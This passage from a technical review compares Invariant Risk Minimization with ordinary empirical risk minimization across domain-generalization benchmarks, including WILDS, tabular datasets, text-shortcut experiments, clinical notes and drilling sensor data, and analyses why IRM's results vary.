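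Ahuja and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by training-domain validation, the rule under which IRM scored 10.2% in DomainBed. In their experiments, IRM reached about 67% accuracy on the original version, probably because they considered only four values of $\lambda$, from 10,000 to 100,000, which left no ERM-like network to select. Restricting the search this way requires deciding in advance not to trust the strongest correlation in the training data.

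In a supplement written as a dialogue, they suggest that many DomainBed datasets are close to covariate shift. People labeled the pictures by eye and would probably give a picture the same label whatever its domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had made a similar observation in the 2020 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, singling out Colored MNIST as the only dataset in which the domain affects the relation between image and label.

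The theorem does not fully cover these datasets, because it assumes that every kind of input can occur in every domain, and a pencil sketch never occurs among photographs. The dialogue treats this lack of overlap as a separate problem for IRM, because it leaves few shared feature values to compare. It also proposes training a separate ERM model on each domain as a practical check. If the domains overlap and the models still disagree a lot, they are probably relying on spurious correlations, and IRM may help.

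### Do the benchmarks contain the right shift?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing spurious correlations. Their evidence is a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers plot many models by their accuracy on familiar data and on new data, the points often lie along a rising line, so models that do better on one also do better on the other.

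In the two-country example with cows and camels, the background rule is right on 85% of the training pictures and the shape rule on 70%. In a new country where the background rule is right 75% of the time, it is still more accurate than the shape rule, so a benchmark that tested on this country would favor the model that relies on the spurious feature. The shape rule does better only if the background rule is right less than 70% of the time.

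A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a similar general condition, that the non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker in the new data. When that happens, the strong positive relation between the two accuracies disappears. In the final version of the 2025 paper, most of the leading datasets audited still show accuracy on the line. The paper lists the few that are suitable and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

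Others read the same pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, which would make ERM a sensible default. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, reply that the pattern can result from mixing different kinds of test examples. If 90% of the test pictures show the usual background, the background rule scores 90% overall but fails on all the rest. Their method, OODSelect, searches standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which the pattern does not hold, and finds groups with a recognizable common theme. A search for failures will find some by chance in any large dataset, but chance alone would not usually produce a common theme. Finding such groups does not show that IRM would do better on them.

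Researchers also disagree on what makes a good benchmark. *NICO++* (2023) presents it as an advantage that its images vary a lot between domains while the relation between image and label changes little. The analysis by Ahuja and colleagues implies that ERM and IRM should do about equally well on such data. *OoD Bench* (2022) instead measures two dimensions of distribution shift separately.

Unsuitable datasets can explain why IRM did not win on PACS or Office-Home, but not its 10.2% on Colored MNIST, where the correlation does reverse and the obstacle was model selection. A recent paper, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, also reports poor results for IRM on Colored MNIST. With 5,000 images per training environment, IRM scored below ERM's 27.2% on the reversed test. The paper's own method reached 45.2%, still below chance. The paper attributes IRM's result to a mismatch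 between IRM's invariance condition and data in which the label causes the color. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the label also determines the color in the 2019 version. The small training set is another possible cause.

### Larger pretrained models

Newer networks have raised accuracy far more than any method did in DomainBed. On Terra Incognita, the best of the 14 methods reached 48.6% under training-domain validation. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* lists six results between 60.7% and 69.6%, from larger or newer networks such as RegNetY-16GF, ConvNeXt-B and a version of CLIP. The highest combines ConvNeXt-B with CORAL and another method, and none of the six is listed as using IRM. The entries differ in network and training method, so they do not show whether IRM would beat ERM on the same large network.

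Pretraining also makes it harder to tell whether a test domain is new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed's protocol here because the usual definition of the task requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights. The ImageNet images used for pretraining are mostly photographs. In DomainBed, ERM scored 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches in PACS, and 59.6% on photographs and 12.2% on quick drawings in DomainNet. Drawings also contain less detail, so pretraining may not be the only reason for these gaps.

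In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that some critical applications need models that are more robust to spurious correlations. He disagrees with the assumption, which he says researchers tend to make, that standard training on very large datasets will guarantee accuracy in use.

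## Hospitals, camera traps and text: IRM on field data

IRM has rarely beaten ERM on data from real hospitals, cameras and users, and on some tasks it has done far worse. Its large wins come from text experiments where researchers chose a shortcut, varied its strength between environments and then reversed it for the test. A study of drilling wells reports a smaller win on unmanipulated data, but the networks it compares differ in design as well as in training method.

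### Nine datasets from WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test than cartoons and sketches. *Wilds* (2020), a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, includes such images among its ten datasets, which have domains that arise in practice. Several have far more domains than DomainBed's datasets. One training set covers more than 200 camera traps, another 5,008 reviewers, and a third more than 5,300 code repositories.

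Koh and colleagues chose settings using a separate validation set with its own distribution shift. For the camera traps, the validation pictures come from cameras that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. A shortcut that works only at the training cameras does not help on this validation data, and hundreds of cameras remain for training, so the setup avoids two problems that IRM had in DomainBed.

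They used the validation set to tune IRM's penalty weight and to decide when to stop training. These are the test results, with standard deviations. Higher is better in every row:

| Dataset | What changes | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animal species) | Camera trap | Macro F1 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumors) | Hospital | Accuracy, % | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
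| RxRx1 (treated cells) | Experimental batch | Accuracy, % | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | Molecular structure | Average precision, % | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy, % | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |
| FMoW (land use) | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy, % | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| PovertyMap (wealth) | Country | Correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
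| Amazon (star ratings) | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer, % | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |
| Py150 (code completion) | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names, % | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 0.2 |

(Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The benchmark has no IRM result for the tenth dataset, which is about finding wheat heads in photographs.)

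ERM left plenty of room for improvement. On Camelyon17, for example, it scored 93.2% on new images from the training hospitals but only 70.3% on images from the test hospital. Yet IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine datasets. On Camelyon17 and PovertyMap, the gap is no larger than the standard deviations, and Zhang and colleagues later found IRMv1 slightly ahead of ERM on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, RxRx1 and the molecular dataset, the gap is far too large to be noise.

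All three of those tasks have many outputs: 182 species, 1,139 genetic treatments and 128 laboratory tests. Choe and colleagues had found that IRMv1's lead shrank as they added classes to Colored MNIST, and in DomainBed IRM did worst on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. The link between more classes and worse results for IRM is loose, though, since it lost only 2.3 points on satellite images with 62 classes.

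RxRx1 also provides very little data for estimating the IRM penalty. Each of its 33 training batches contains one image per treatment, so whether a classifier is optimal in a batch has to be estimated from a single example of each class.

IRM with a penalty weight near zero is almost the same as ERM, so losses of 12 to 22 points suggest that the search included no such weight and that the weights it did include were large enough to do harm. The table is good evidence against using IRM with those settings, but it does not show that every penalty weight would hurt.

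Koh and colleagues partly attribute the poor results of the methods they tested to the fact that researchers had designed most of them for other problems. Their examples are CORAL and Group DRO (a form of robust optimization that minimizes the worst group's loss). This explanation doesn't apply to IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed for new environments.

### A gain from balanced sampling

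CivilComments is the exception, with a gain of ten points. The task is detecting toxic comments on online articles. A classifier can learn to associate toxicity with the mere mention of a group, such as Muslims or Black people, and then flag harmless comments. The score is the lowest accuracy on toxic or non-toxic comments that mention any one of eight such groups. ERM scored 56.0%, although its average accuracy was 92.2%.

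Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain to their implementation, which oversamples the minority domain. If 10% of the comments fall into a minority domain, ordinary batches give it 10% of the weight, while batches drawn equally from two domains give it 50%, with or without an invariance penalty. The other results support this explanation. CORAL, which uses the same kind of sampling with a different penalty, scored 65.6%, and Group DRO, which directly increases the weight of the worst group, scored 70.0%. The CivilComments training data also contain all the groups, so the dataset does not test performance in new environments.

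The same problem affects a more recent comparison on artificial image tasks, in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026). On Waterbirds, IRM's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 84.4%, against 23.7% for ERM. But IRM was trained on equal samples from each environment, and ERM was not. Four other methods with the same sampling as IRM scored between 84.7% and 85.6%, so the sampling probably explains most of the difference.

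On the hard version of Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, IRM's average accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 77.4% for ERM. Sampling is unlikely to be the cause this time, because three other methods that sampled in the same way, including CORAL, scored within one point of ERM.

### Ships, weather and causal features

Tabular data should suit IRM better than pixels, since each column is already a meaningful variable. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tested ten methods on three tabular regression problems. Two involve predicting a cargo ship's power use, one with synthetic data and the other with real sensor readings, across domains that differ in wind speed and time. The third involves predicting air temperature in new climates and later months.

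Each method had 20 random settings, and Kolesnikov selected among them using validation data from shifted domains. The whole search ran three times. These are the mean absolute errors on shifted test data, so lower is better:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ship power, synthetic (kW) | 932 ± 16 | 934 ± 20 |
| Ship power, real (kW) | 1,576 ± 133 | 1,782 ± 168 |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.741 ± 0.008 | 1.737 ± 0.016 |

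IRM and ERM tied in two of the three comparisons. On the real ship data, IRM's error was 13% higher than ERM's, though the results varied a lot between repetitions. ERM's error on that dataset was 58% higher under shifted conditions than under familiar ones, so IRM did not help where improvement was most needed. Adding the information bottleneck gave an error of 1,531 kW on the real ships, slightly better than ERM, but 1,136 kW on the synthetic ones, much worse than ERM.

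*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether causal features help at all on such data. It compared models that used only causal features with models that used every available feature, on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate, in new domains as well as familiar ones. Causal machine-learning methods also did no better than standard predictors trained on the same features.

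As in Example 1, dropping non-causal features raises the error immediately and helps only if those features later become very unreliable predictors. In the tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, they evidently stayed reliable enough to be worth keeping. They may be less reliable in other tasks, but these results weaken the case for using only causal features by default.

### Text with an artificial shortcut

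In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often rely on shortcuts, such as treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM when it works and when it doesn't*, used this task to test how far IRM's success carries over to realistic text. They started with an artificial dataset and an artificial bias, moved on to natural text with an artificial bias, and ended with natural text and a natural bias.

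*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dranker and colleagues found IRM kept little of its advantage over ERM in natural settings, because it was difficult to learn complex features in place of the bias. The result also depended on dataset size and on how common and how strong the bias was.

The choice of environments mattered too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* notes that the benefit was limited when the environments were text genres, but larger when Dranker and colleagues built environments that differed in how often a known bias occurred. As on Colored MNIST, the penalty cannot detect a shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment, and a negation word may be equally reliable across genres.

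*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* itself, from November 2026, uses environments of the second kind. The classifier is a single linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters, which stays frozen. The three tasks are to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, to sort news articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each task comes with three kinds of shortcut:

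- **Inserted words:** a word such as "moon" or "sun" appears before common words like "the" and "of". It matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word follows this variable closely in training and is always the opposite in the test.
- **Selection:** the text is unchanged, but the training data contain mostly examples that fit a pattern, such as long romances and short thrillers. The test contains only exceptions.

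These are the test accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Shortcut | Method | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | ERM | 11.7% | 41.7% | 14.7% |
| Inserted words | IRM | 67.2% | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | ERM | 50.1% | 24.4% | 62.2% |
| Confounding | IRM | 63.8% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Selection | ERM | 54.4% | 75.6% | 20.9% |
| Selection | IRM | 72.1% | 83.6% | 70.1% |

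IRM scored 7 to 58 points higher in all nine comparisons. On data that resembled the training set, it scored 2 to 12 points lower.

As in the 2019 experiment, the penalty weight was chosen using test-like data. The value of 100 was picked from four candidates by their accuracy under the reversed shortcut. The results were not very sensitive to the exact value, since weights of 50 and 75 also beat ERM in most of the tests with inserted words and selection.

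The confounding results are less certain. In the penalty search, ERM beat IRM in every confounding test, by two to five points at the chosen weight, although the paper's text says IRM was always ahead. ERM's accuracy on news was also 78% to 88% in the search, but only 24.4% in the main results. The search may have used a milder version of the test, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Label noise again affects the comparison. The experiment with inserted words flips 20% of the training labels so that the real content of the text does not easily predict them better than the inserted words do. Without flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7% on news and IRM 73.3% in the penalty search. With 25% flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM reached 80.5%. On the other two tasks, IRM was ahead even without noise.

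### Biographies and actors

Two further experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* use more natural shortcuts. The first starts from 397,000 short biographies. The classifier must distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, and names and pronouns reveal each person's gender. In the training environments, 99% and 80% of people are of the usual gender for their profession, while the test set contains only exceptions, such as male nurses. A quarter of the training labels are wrong, again to encourage the classifier to use the shortcut.

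IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%, with a gain on every pair. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), because ERM relied less on gender when the professions were easier to tell apart, such as rapper and nurse. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM gained 39 points but still scored only 47.1%, below chance. The association between gender and profession comes from real biographies, but the two environments and the complete reversal of that association were constructed for the experiment.

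In the second experiment, 5% of the film reviews in the training data mention an actor who hints at the verdict, Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The hint is right 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. The test combines unchanged reviews, reviews with the matching actor and reviews with the wrong one:

| Method | Unchanged | Matching actor | Wrong actor | Whole test |
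|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

With a strong penalty, IRM depended much less on the actor, but its overall accuracy was lower. With $\lambda = 10$, it beat ERM's overall accuracy by 0.6 points but still relied heavily on the actor. The strong penalty also overcorrected on positive reviews, where accuracy rose by five points when the negative actor appeared, so the model was not invariant to the actor. Averaging over positive and negative reviews partly hides this.

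Researchers have also tried invariance penalties in training language models, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* summarizes two cases. Peyrard and colleagues (2022) developed an invariant version of language modeling, whose benefits were clearer in controlled bias-removal tests than on large, mixed collections of text. *Causal-Debias* (2023) adds an invariance loss to fine-tuning and swaps demographic terms in the training text, which reduced stereotyped associations without harming the main task.

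IRM's large gains on text all come from similarly designed experiments. The training environments differ mainly in how reliable one known shortcut is, each class makes up the same share of every environment, and the shortcut is reversed in the test data. The linear layer also has fewer than a thousand weights per output, so it is unlikely to memorize its training data.

### When the source predicts the label

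Hospital records often break the second of these conditions. Suppose one site contributes notes on patients whom doctors suspected of drug use, and another contributes notes on ordinary admissions. Drug use is then more common in the first set, so a classifier can learn to predict it from abbreviations that identify the site instead of from information about the patient. Tan and colleagues use the term "provenance shift" for a change in this relation between source and label.

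They fine-tuned BERT, a language model released in 2018, on six text datasets. In training, the label was positive for about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other, and the test reversed this. For three of the datasets, an attribute such as the patient's sex took the place of the source. Each method had 16 random settings, and the selection used validation data with the same correlation as the training data. These are the accuracies on the worst group in the reversed test, averaged over five runs. Downsampling means throwing away examples until source and label are unrelated:

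| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use in clinical notes (by hospital) | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| Deaths in hospital (by type of admission) | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| Hate speech (by data source) | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Deaths in hospital (by sex) | 28% | 31% | 51% |
| Language inference (by genre) | 36% | 40% | 63% |
| Toxic comments (by group mentioned) | 51% | 54% | 72% |

IRM beat ERM on five datasets and tied on the sixth, but its average gain was only 2.5 points, and the gain on each dataset was about as large as the variation between runs. Downsampling gained 16 points on average. ERM also drew equally from both sources, so balanced sampling does not explain IRM's small lead this time.

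The selected settings suggest that IRM trained much like ERM. On four of the six datasets, the penalty weight $\lambda$ was set to rise only after training had ended. On the clinical notes about drug use, for example, it was due to rise to about 270 after 3,211 steps, but training lasted only 500. On the other two datasets, the weight was only 1.9. If the toolkit follows the 2019 schedule, in which $\lambda$ is 1 until the rise, no selected model trained with a strong penalty. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a strong penalty.

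There is reason to doubt that IRM would have helped. It treats each site as an environment, and the sites have different proportions of positive labels. Suppose a phrase is twice as common in positive notes as in negative ones at both sites. A note with this phrase has a 33% chance of being positive at the site where 20% of notes are positive, and an 89% chance at the site where 80% are. No single classifier can be optimal for both, even though the phrase is equally strong evidence at each. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes the same conflict for tasks in which the label causes the text, and avoids it by keeping the classes balanced.

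Downsampling removes the conflict by making the proportions equal. Like IRM, it requires knowing the source of every training example. It is harder to use when there are many sources or some are rare, because the rarest combination of source and label limits how much data remains.

### Drilling into unseen wells

IRM did better in a study of oil, gas and geothermal drilling. A drill bit can stop for a few seconds and then spin at several times its normal speed, which slows the work and damages equipment. Sensors near the bit can measure this, but they are expensive and usually cannot send detailed data to the surface in time. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate how severe the problem was from one minute of surface measurements, such as the torque on the drill string.

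Each well is a domain. The networks trained on six wells and faced three test wells from two other fields. The comparison also included an adversarial method, which trains the features so that a second network cannot tell which well they came from. These are the errors, averaged over five runs. The measure compares the predicted and true curves after stretching them in time to fit:

| Test well | Ordinary training | IRM | Adversarial |
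|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| Second | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| Third | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

IRM reduced the error on all three wells, by about 8% on average, compared with 11% for the adversarial method. The ordinary network also misclassified most of the severe episodes as moderate, an error that IRM and the adversarial method made much less often.

Nobody inserted or reversed a shortcut in these drilling data. Like the data in the successful text experiments, they contain a relation that plausibly stays the same everywhere. The physics linking surface torque to the bit's motion does not change from field to field, even though the rock and equipment do.

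The ordinary network, however, passes its features straight to a single output unit, while the IRM network adds several layers before the output. Yahia and colleagues did not train the larger network without the penalty, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra layers. They selected a penalty weight of only 1, the middle of the five values they tried, and do not report how much the results varied between runs.

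Retraining the ordinary network's first two layers on the first 10% of a new well's labeled data took about a minute and a half and lowered the errors on the three wells to 0.110, 0.060 and 0.100. These errors match IRM's on the third well and are lower on the other two, so an operator who can afford a downhole sensor for the start of a well may not need an invariance penalty.
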